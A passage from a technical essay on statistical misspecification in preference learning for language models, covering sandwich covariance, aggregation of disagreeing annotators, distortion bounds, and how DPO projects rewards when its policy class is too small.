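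Comparing $J$ and $V$ entry by entry is difficult because, with $k$ weights, each matrix has $k(k+1)/2$ distinct entries, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 features. Golden and colleagues report that earlier versions of the test behaved badly in logistic regression, possibly because they compared too many entries at once. They propose comparing summaries instead, such as the average diagonal entry of $J^{-1}V$, which is 1 when $V=J$. In their simulations, with samples of 1,000 to 16,000, tests based on such summaries performed well at the larger sizes. However, a summary can hide differences that cancel, as when diagonal entries of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1.

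Even a test that compares every entry misses some errors completely. In the coffee example, where the score must be proportional to the number of spoonfuls, $\eta^\dagger=0$ and $s=1/2$ for every pair. The factor $1-2s$ is then zero, so $V=J$ whatever people prefer. More data would not lead the test to reject the model, even though the model's predictions are wrong. The same happens with the three flatmates whose preferences form a cycle, because the best scores for their three dinners are equal. The test is also weak when most predictions are close to 50%, because $1-2s$ is then small.

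Passing the test therefore does not show that the model is correct, as Golden and colleagues caution. The test also cannot show that annotators want what the designers want.

### The target depends on the comparisons

Buja and colleagues stress that when a model is only an approximation, the best approximation depends on the distribution of the inputs. The dependence of $r^\dagger$ on $\mu$ is an instance of this. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the argument from linear regression to maximum likelihood in general, and uses it to define a fitted quantity as well specified if it does not depend on that distribution.

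A confidence interval for $\eta^\dagger$ therefore describes the best weights under one particular $\mu$. Two teams could ask the same annotators to compare responses from different language models and obtain intervals that are both correct but do not overlap.

Misspecification also adds a source of sampling error. The matrix $V$ splits into

$$V=\mathbb E_\mu\big[p^*(1-p^*)\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[(p^*-s)^2\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

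The term with $p^*(1-p^*)$ comes from the randomness of annotators' choices. The term with $(p^*-s)^2$ comes from the random draw of pairs, and it would remain even if the developers knew $p^*$ exactly for every pair in their data. If a sample contains more 100-word differences than usual, the fitted weight for length shifts, because the weight that best fits these pairs differs from the one that best fits the 300-word pairs. When the model is correct, the same weight fits all pairs and the term vanishes.

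In the length example where only large differences matter, the draw of pairs accounts for 14% of the variance. The developers would need new pairs to reduce that part, since asking more annotators about the same pairs would not change it.

### Freedman's objection

David Freedman objected in 2006 that the sandwich covariance solves the wrong problem, an objection that also appears in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). He argued that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the correction hardly matters. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance but not the bias, and the parameters are probably meaningless "except perhaps as descriptive statistics".

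King and Roberts (2015) make a similar point in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. They argue that when a model is misspecified enough for its classical and robust standard errors to diverge, it is very optimistic to assume that the misspecification biases nothing else. They recommend using the divergence as a diagnostic and then looking for a better model.

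Defenders of the method reply that the projection is well defined whether or not the model is true. Buja and colleagues separate defining a quantity from asking whether it is meaningful for a given distribution, and they point out that an analyst may keep a model known to be wrong because it is easy to interpret. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) defends common practice in economics on related grounds. It finds substantial misspecification in many of the published papers it examines, and it argues that their authors' methods make sense if any model we can fit to data is almost certainly wrong.

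This reply works for prediction on $\mu$. Among all rewards in the class, $r^\dagger$ has the lowest expected logistic loss on new comparisons from the same source, and the sandwich covariance measures the precision of its estimate. A developer does not need $r^\dagger$ to be the true reward to forecast how annotators will judge the next batch of similar pairs or to summarize how they judged the last one. The summary may still be crude, as in the coffee example.

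The reply fails when developers optimize a policy, because the policy then produces responses that may be rare or absent in $\mu$. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the longer response 90% of the time at both length differences. With 1,000 comparisons, the sandwich interval for the weight on length runs from about 0.87 to 1.17. For a response 1,000 words longer than its rival, the interval for the reward difference is ten times as wide, from 8.7 to 11.7. The longer response therefore looks clearly better, but nobody compared responses that far apart, and annotators might well dislike the longer one. The interval covers the uncertainty about $\eta^\dagger$ but rests on the assumption that reward keeps rising linearly with length. Freedman's complaint about bias applies fully here, since optimization requires $r^\dagger$ to be close to $r^*$ on the new responses, which no variance estimate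 can establish.

### Leaderboards and learned rewards

The large-sample approximation is easier to justify for public chatbot leaderboards, which need one weight per chatbot rather than weights for thousands of features. On LM Arena, people see two chatbots' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a score with a confidence interval. The sandwich formula applies directly, with $\Delta\phi$ having a 1 for one chatbot, a $-1$ for the other and zeros elsewhere. The analyst fixes one score because the model depends only on differences between scores.

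Sandwich intervals for these scores stay valid when voters' preferences violate the model, provided that the votes are independent or the analyst groups the dependent ones. The intervals then describe the projection for the match-ups that took place, so if three chatbots beat one another in a cycle, their ranking can depend on how often each pair met.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid this dependence by choosing the target before choosing a model. They define a chatbot's score as a known function of the preference probabilities for each prompt, averaged over prompts. One option is the Borda score, the average probability that the chatbot beats each of the others. Another is rank centrality, in which a hypothetical rater keeps switching between chatbots according to these probabilities, and each chatbot's score is the share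 of time the rater spends on it in the long run. A third option, a Bradley–Terry version, fits scores to the log-odds of all pairs by least squares. It weights every pair equally, regardless of how often the two chatbots were compared, and recovers the usual scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

To estimate such a score, Frauen and colleagues predict the preference probabilities with any machine-learning method, and they may also use another language model as a judge. Inserting these predictions directly into the formula would carry their errors into the scores, so the method adds a correction based on the difference between actual votes and predictions. The correction gives more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to receive one. The resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples, but only if every pair has some chance of receiving a vote for every prompt and that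 chance does not depend on the outcome, given the prompt.

The choice of score remains a matter of judgement. Frauen and colleagues note that no ranking method is best by every criterion. For example, their least-squares version is more sensitive than the Borda score to near-unanimous pairs, because a tiny change in such a pair's win rate can greatly change its log-odds.

Work on reward models more often assumes that the true reward lies in the class. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets annotators differ in how reliably they choose the better answer, but assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. It derives confidence intervals for the reward of individual answers and also uses their lower ends to select among candidates. Modelling the differences in reliability removes one source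 of misspecification, but if the linear assumption fails, the theory does not guarantee that the intervals contain the true reward.

A Bayesian posterior also concentrates on $r^\dagger$, so its narrowing does not show that the model is correct. Each comparison multiplies a reward's posterior weight by the probability that reward gave to the observed choice, so the posterior eventually concentrates on the reward with the lowest expected loss. In the coffee example, the expected loss is 0.693 at $\eta=0$ and 0.918 at $\eta=1$. With equal prior weights, 100 comparisons typically favour $\eta=0$ by about six billion to one, even though its predictions are wrong. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) uses such a posterior to infer how much a user values different qualities in a response, and states that it concentrates on the user's true weights if the Bradley–Terry model holds.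 In the paper's simulations, nominal 90% intervals contained the true weights about 89% of the time with only 10 or 25 comparisons, but the simulated choices came from the same model and prior that the method assumes. When the model is wrong, the posterior's width is also unreliable, because in large samples its covariance approaches $J^{-1}/n$ rather than the sandwich covariance. In the length example where the size of the difference hardly matters, a 95% credible interval would contain $\eta^\dagger$ only 87% of the time.

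## Human preferences that no single reward reproduces

If every response to a prompt can have its own score, the reward class contains every possible reward, and $r^\dagger$ fails to reproduce $p^*$ only when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward class that is too small adds a separate error.

### Matching wins

The derivative of the expected loss, given earlier, is zero when the model predicts the right total number of wins for each response. The loss is convex in the scores, so any scores that meet this condition minimize it. The condition constrains each response's total wins, but not which other responses it beats.

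If all pairs appear equally often, $r^\dagger$ ranks responses by Borda score, their average probability of beating the others. Suppose $r^\dagger$ scores $y_1$ above $y_2$. The model gives $y_1$ better odds than $y_2$ against every third response, and better than even odds against $y_2$ itself. So $y_1$ has more fitted wins than $y_2$, and by the condition above it also has more actual wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for preferences pooled from people who disagree.

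The scores can lose a lot of information when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, $r^\dagger$ is flat, as it was for the three flatmates. The model then predicts 50% for each pair, which raises the expected log loss by 0.37 nats per comparison over predicting the true probabilities. A policy optimized against this reward stays at the reference policy.

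The fitted ranking can also contradict the majority. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.95. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, $(0.45+0.95)/2=0.70$ for B, and 0.25 for C. With A's reward fixed at 0, $r^\dagger$ is about 0.44 for B and $-0.89$ for C, so B ranks first. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy produces B thousands of times as often as A.

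| Pair | Annotators | Fit, pairs equally common | Fit, 80% of comparisons A with B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 71% | 76% |
| B preferred to C | 95% | 79% | 74% |

When the pairs are equally common, the model underestimates how often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 16 percentage points each. These errors form a cycle, so they cancel in every response's win total.

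A returns to first place once A–B comparisons exceed two thirds of the data, if the other two pairs split the rest equally. At 80%, A leads B by 0.10. A weighted version of the Borda result explains this. When developers draw the two responses of a pair independently from one distribution, $r^\dagger$ ranks each response by its chance of beating another draw from that distribution, with a draw of the same response counted as half a win. Drawing A and B eight times as often as C produces the 80% split. B then rarely faces C, so its reliable wins over C add little to its overall chance of winning.

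The least-squares scores of Frauen and colleagues behave differently. The three pairs have log-odds of 0.20, 0.20 and 2.94, which give scores of about 0.13 for A, 0.91 for B and $-1.05$ for C. The nearly unanimous pair widens B's lead over A from 0.44 to 0.78, and B would stay first even with more comparisons between A and B.

### A perfect fit to the wrong target

A reward can also reproduce $p^*$ exactly and still rank options differently from $r^*$, the average utility of the people the model serves. Suppose 70% of them favour option 1 over option 0 by 2 units of utility, 30% favour option 0 by 20 units, and everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own utilities. The first group picks option 1 in 88% of comparisons and the second almost never does, so the pooled probability is about 0.62. The fitted reward therefore favours option 1 by 0.47, but the mean utility difference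 is $0.7\times2-0.3\times20=-4.6$, so $r^*$ favours option 0.

With only one pair, a single reward difference can match any probability, so the fit is exact. The divergence is zero, White's information-matrix test has nothing to detect, and more comparisons only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise. The pooled probability also depends very little on how strongly the opponents feel. If they opposed option 1 by 4 units instead of 20, it would still be about 0.62, but the mean utility difference would be $+0.2$.

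*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which the 70% who prefer option 1 gain just 1 unit of utility from it. The pooled probability of choosing option 1 stays above 51% however much the other 30% lose, so the fitted reward still favours option 1 even as the loss in mean utility grows without limit.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences annotators but is not given to the reward model. Examples are an annotator's identity, momentary errors of judgement, and instructions that differ between batches of data. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled comparisons therefore makes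 the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

The three-response example can arise in the same way. Suppose 50% of annotators rank A over B over C, 5% rank A over C over B, and 45% rank B over C over A, and they always choose according to their ranking. The pooled probabilities are 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C, and 0.95 for B over C. A is divisive, with 55% of annotators ranking it first and 45% ranking it last.

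Whether B should rank first depends on how much people like their second choice. Suppose each person's favourite response has utility 1 and their least favourite has utility 0. If the middle response has utility 0.5, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C, and $r^\dagger$ ranks the responses correctly. If the middle response has utility 0.1, the averages are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.05, and A should rank first. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so no method can determine from them which ranking is right.

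Siththaranjan and colleagues prove both points in general. The learned ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility even if a majority favours the response with the higher mean utility in every pair, and no deterministic algorithm recovers the ranking by mean utility for every population, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that a response's Borda score averages its percentile in each person's ranking of all the responses, instead of each person's utility for it. A person's top response therefore counts the same whether they love it or only narrowly prefer it to the others.

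The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by mean utility if people's deviations from that mean are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. Random slips of attention might produce such deviations, but stable differences in taste or income usually won't, because some responses divide people more than others.

Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda rule. In the three-response example, suppose some of the annotators who rank A over B over C claim to prefer C to B. If those who misreport make up more than 30% of all annotators, A's Borda score exceeds B's and the fitted reward ranks A first.

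Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each response, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which annotators had labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model fitted to both halves scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The rate was 52% for a model fitted only to the helpfulness data and 4% for one fitted only to the harmlessness data. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its fitted distribution cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using this low percentile, because the same distributional model had a rate of 32% without it. The experiment compared scores for existing responses and did not train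 a chatbot on them.

### The sign estimator

The impossibility result covers arbitrary populations, so it can fail if we restrict how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that deviations from the mean utility are symmetric, meaning that a person's deviation is as likely to take any given value as its negative. The probability that a randomly drawn person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ then exceeds one half exactly when $y_1$ has the higher mean utility. If the means are equal, each difference in utility is as common as its negative by symmetry, and because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, the average probability of choosing $y_1$ is one half. Raising the mean utility of $y_1$ raises this probability.

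The usual fit can still rank responses wrongly under symmetry. Suppose everyone values a plain answer 1 unit above a refusal, while half of users value a joking answer 5 units above the refusal and half value it 2 units below. The joking answer has the higher mean value, 1.5 against 1. People choose the plain answer over the refusal 73% of the time, the joking answer over the refusal 56%, and the joking answer over the plain one 51%. With equally common pairs, $r^\dagger$ is about 0.69 for the plain answer, 0.49 for the joking answer and 0 for the refusal. Disagreement pulls pooled probabilities towards 50%, which here puts the joking answer below the plain one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Shirali et al., 2026) describes the effect of pooling as a variance term that reflects how dispersed preferences are.

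Aouad and colleagues show that, for linear rewards whose feature differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of the users' own weights. Each user counts according to the average variance of their choices, so people with stronger preferences count less. A choice that someone makes 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a choice at even odds.

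The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the reward ranks the wrong way round. Under symmetry, its minimizer orders the compared responses by mean utility, which in the example puts the joking answer first. For linear rewards it recovers the direction of the mean weights but not their length, so developers must still choose how strongly to optimize. It also needs more data, because its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, versus four times for an ordinary estimate of $r^\dagger$. Narrow majorities also take many comparisons to detect. Putting the 51% majority two standard errors from an even split would take about 4,600 comparisons of the joking and plain answers.

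Minimizing the count exactly is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. Replacing the count with a convex loss, as is standard, would defeat the purpose because the logistic loss is one such loss.

In an experiment with the sign estimator, GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people using survey answers from real Americans and judged 43,834 pairs of responses. The angle between the fitted weights and the true mean weights fell from 63° with the usual fit to 41° with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the preferences implied by the true mean fell from 12–13% of pairs to about 8%. The simulated preferences did not satisfy symmetry, so the result suggests some robustness to asymmetry. But the true mean reward was linear in the same features by construction, so neither method had any error from a limited reward class.

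The sign estimator does not solve the 70/30 example. The utilities in that example are far from symmetric, 62% of choices favour option 1, and the estimator ranks option 1 first, as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst case without symmetry. It defines a method's distortion as the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$. The parameter $\kappa$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility.

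If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

Gölz and colleagues suggest $\kappa\approx4.6$, at which a user comparing the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34. It comes from a population such as one in which 2% of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 98% value the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.0087. The minority's strong preferences offset the majority's weak ones, so every pair splits evenly. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of the others, but the comparison data can't identify it.

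Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the allowed divergence from the reference policy. To bound its distortion, let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the average utilities of two policies and $\ell=(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. Bounding the logistic function with straight lines shows that the first policy's win rate is at most $\tfrac12+\kappa(\tfrac14U_1-\ell U_2)$. If the first is the Nash policy and the second is the best policy, this win rate is at least half, so $\tfrac14U_1\ge\ell U_2$ and $U_2/U_1$ is at most $1/(4\ell)=D(\kappa)$. In the 70/30 example, rescaling utilities to lie between 0 and 1 gives $\kappa=20$ and average utilities of 0.07 for option 1 and 0.30 for option 0. Nash learning also chooses option 1, whose average utility is lower by a factor of 4.3,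 within the guaranteed limit of about 10.

Optimizing a fitted Bradley–Terry reward has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on divergence from the reference policy, the distortion is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and at most $D(\kappa)^2$, which is 5.5 at $\kappa=4.6$. Gölz and colleagues apply the same bounds to chatbot leaderboards, where the top-ranked chatbot may serve the average user worse than a lower-ranked one. With a limit on divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and it can be arbitrarily large if developers draw the two responses in a pair in a correlated way.

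The exponential case resembles the earlier example with A, B and C. Suppose $\kappa=4.6$, 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 4% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. People prefer A to B 70% of the time. But if the data contain C 200 times as often as A or B, the fitted scores of A and B depend almost entirely on their comparisons with C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A only 4.6%, so B gets the higher score. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the optimized policy cannot move far enough to reach C and settles on B, whose average utility is about a fifth of A's.

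This construction depends on the comparisons coming from a distribution very different from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of the method that clips extreme rewards. In a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa B$ up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times $\kappa$, and no method can improve on this except in the constant. The paper concludes that disagreement among users alone does not usually make the method break down, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

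The two papers are compatible, since the reply accepts the exponential examples and explains their cause. The reply applies directly if the reference policy generated the compared responses, but developers often use responses from other models, and then $B$ can be enormous. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average divergence of 456 nats between two models of the Gemma family, and a bound on the log ratio cannot be smaller than its average. A loss bound proportional to 456 guarantees almost nothing, although typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case.

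Knowing something about each user can reduce the loss. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that responds to a user's membership of known, possibly overlapping groups. The policy achieves $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, and a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion of the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the original worst-case bound applies again.

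### Models without a reward

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent cyclic preferences. Ye and colleagues trained a general preference model and a Bradley–Terry model on the same data. On a benchmark's reasoning questions, the Bradley–Terry model was 74.2% accurate and the general model 80.7% when both started from Gemma-2B. When both started from LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 87.8% and 94.8%. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on ordinary chat.

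They also cite the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models as a possible sign that the formula fits badly. This is weak evidence, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only slightly more often than that, and such disagreement limits any model's accuracy.

In exchange, developers no longer have a single number to maximize and must instead solve a game between two policies, whose solution may randomize among responses. In the 0.9 cycle with no penalty for divergence, the solution produces A, B and C each a third of the time. In the example where A beats B and C, the solution always produces A. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed dataset still assumes that the class of preference models contains $p^*$, which moves the realizability assumption from rewards to preferences. The guarantee also requires the data to cover the target policy's responses against those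 of every possible opponent. Since the model learns pooled probabilities, it reproduces the 62% in the 70/30 example exactly and still favours option 1.

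## Reward classes too small to contain the true reward

Suppose now that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward $r^*$ that matches what the designers want, but that the reward class does not contain $r^*$. Any error in $r^\dagger$ then comes only from the class being too small.

### What a linear fit gets right

For a linear reward $r=\eta^\top\phi$, setting the gradient of the expected loss to zero gives

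$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r^\dagger)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big]=0,$$

where $\Delta r^*$ and $\Delta r^\dagger$ are the true and fitted reward differences for a compared pair. The difference between the two probabilities is the residual. If the two responses in a pair come in random order, the residuals and the feature differences both average zero, so the condition means that the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature difference. When each response has a feature of its own, this is the rule that fitted wins must equal actual wins. A reward with 4,096 features satisfies only 4,096 such equations, however many pairs there are. The residuals can have any relation to a property that no combination of the features measures.

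For example, suppose every compared pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, one of them 100 words longer, and the longer answer is correct in 60% of pairs. Annotators value correctness at 2 units of reward and don't care about length, so they pick the correct answer 88% of the time. If length is the only feature, the fitted weight is 0.31 per 100 words, because annotators pick the longer answer in 58% of all comparisons. The model underestimates the probability that they pick the longer answer by 30 percentage points when that answer is correct and overestimates it by 46 points when it is incorrect. Weighted by 60% and 40%, these errors cancel, as the condition requires. But the model predicts that annotators will pick the correct answer only 52% of the time. If the longer answer were correct in 40% of pairs instead, the same preferences would give a weight of $-0.31$.

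The condition also shows which errors have little effect on the fit. The residual equals $w\,(\Delta r^*-\Delta r^\dagger)$, where $w$ is the average slope of the logistic function between the two reward differences. The fit is therefore a weighted least-squares regression of true reward differences on feature differences, with weights that depend on the solution. The slope is small where the winner is nearly certain, so mistaking a true difference of 5 for 3 counts about an eleventh as much as mistaking 1 for $-1$.

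### Direct preference optimization as a projection

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of its policies $\pi_\theta$ still form a reward class. If the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, as in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, this class would contain every reward. But a language model with a fixed number of parameters $\theta$ can produce only some distributions, so it can express only some rewards.

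In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) apply the decomposition into entropy and divergence to these implicit rewards. They conclude that, with unlimited data, DPO projects $r^*$ onto the rewards the policy class can express.

An example with one prompt and three responses shows what can happen when the reward class is too small to contain the true reward. The responses A, B and C have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The learned policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and produces A, B and C in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Its implicit rewards, up to a constant, are $t(1,-1,0)$ with $t=\beta\theta$. Ranking B above A requires a negative $t$, which also ranks C above A, so the class cannot express the true order of B over A over C.

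Let $w_{AB}$, $w_{AC}$ and $w_{BC}$ be the shares of comparisons that each pair receives. The model's reward differences for the three pairs are $2t$, $t$ and $-t$, and the true differences are $-1$, 1 and 2. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $t$ is therefore

$$2w_{AB}\big[\sigma(2t)-\sigma(-1)\big]+w_{AC}\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(1)\big]-w_{BC}\big[\sigma(-t)-\sigma(2)\big].$$

With equal shares this is zero at $t\approx-0.43$, so B stays on top. To find where the sign of $t$ changes, set $t=0$, which turns the derivative into

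$$0.462\,w_{AB}-0.231\,w_{AC}+0.381\,w_{BC}.$$

The loss is convex in $t$, so its minimum lies at a positive $t$ exactly when this expression is negative. If A–C comparisons make up a share $w$ of the total and the other two pairs split the rest equally, this happens when $0.231\,w>0.421\,(1-w)$, or $w>0.646$. So when more than about 65% of comparisons are between A and C, the fitted reward ranks B, the best response, below both A and C.

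The table shows the fitted policies for $\beta=1$. Gopalan and colleagues report the 33% and 83% rows. The 83% row uses 50 A–C comparisons and five of each of the other pairs.

| Share of A–C comparisons | $t$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average true reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 50% | −0.22 | 26% | 41% | 33% | 1.08 |
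| 64.6% | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 83% | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |

Annotators prefer A to C 73% of the time, and the model can match this only by raising $t$. Raising $t$ also lowers B's reward, but this barely worsens the fit when few comparisons involve B. The policy's average true reward is $(e^\theta+2e^{-\theta})/(1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$, which is below the reference policy's average of 1 exactly when $\theta$ is positive. So training starts to make the policy worse than the reference policy at the same 65% threshold. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free data, exact optimization, and a reference policy that gives every response a good chance. Gopalan and colleagues take this to show that global coverage is not sufficient.

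A smaller $\beta$ leaves $t$ unchanged but makes the policy more extreme, since $\theta=t/\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, the policy almost always produces B in the 33% case and A in the 83% case.

Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage training, which they say can never lower the average reward. They note in passing that this assumes the reward model has learned $r^*$ accurately. A reward model that scores A, B and C separately would learn $r^*$ accurately from any mix of the three pairs. A reward model restricted to $t(1,-1,0)$ would learn the same $t$ as DPO and produce the same policy. The example therefore shows that a small reward class is dangerous under either method.

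### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives each response an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$. Training adds it to the implicit reward in the loss, and developers discard it afterwards. Without any restriction, these auxiliary variables could explain all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

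The left side is the direction in which the policy would first move if $\delta$ were its reward. Setting it to zero restricts $\delta$ to rewards that, to a first approximation, would not move the policy. These $\delta$ form the null space of a matrix built from the policy's gradients. Near the reference policy, two-stage training produces the same policy from two rewards exactly when they differ by a member of this null space. The auxiliary variables can thus absorb the part of $r^*$ that the policy cannot act on.

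In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same $\delta$, and leaves C's free. The true reward then splits exactly:

$$(1,2,0)=-0.5\,(1,-1,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The sum reproduces every preference probability, so it minimizes the loss regardless of how often each pair is compared. AuxDPO learns $\theta=-0.5$ with both balanced and unbalanced data, which gives an average true reward of 1.20.

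At $\beta=1$, the policy that maximizes true reward minus the divergence penalty does better still, with $\theta\approx-1.0$ and an average true reward of 1.42. AuxDPO does not find it because its theory is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference. There, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between A and B and leaves C's probability almost unchanged. A larger change in either direction also makes C, the worst response, less likely, but the theory's linear approximation omits this benefit.

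Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They compared it with DPO and two variants, IPO and DPOP. They trained on either UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with about 340,000 comparisons, or 80% of the benchmark they tested on. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. For MMLU-Pro, they treated the correct option as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response.

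The table gives the share of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Before preference training, it answered 25.4%.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in some subjects, for example from 38.1% to 32.6% in history, where AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. Another test checked whether a model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. On RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback, DPO improved the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by 14% over the untrained model, and AuxDPO improved it by 43%. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. However, IPO did slightly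 better than AuxDPO with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training.

These gains are substantial, but they may not come from the mechanism the theory describes. The null space is large when $\delta$ ranges over every possible response, because possible responses far outnumber parameters. In training, $\delta$ has only two entries per comparison, or about 680,000 for UltraFeedback, while the largest model has 8 billion parameters. That many gradients will usually be linearly independent, and then only $\delta=0$ satisfies the condition exactly. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. The auxiliary variables might then help in some other way, for instance by compensating for mislabelled comparisons. However, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when the researchers trained only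 a small part of the network, such as the last layer, which favours the misspecification account.

### Which method suffers more

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage training when either method's class may be too small. It assumes exact optimization, Bradley–Terry annotators and unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from the reference policy. It judges a policy by its average true reward minus the divergence penalty. The "best policy" below is the one that maximizes this value among all possible policies.

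| Reward class contains $r^*$ | Policy class contains the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both methods can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

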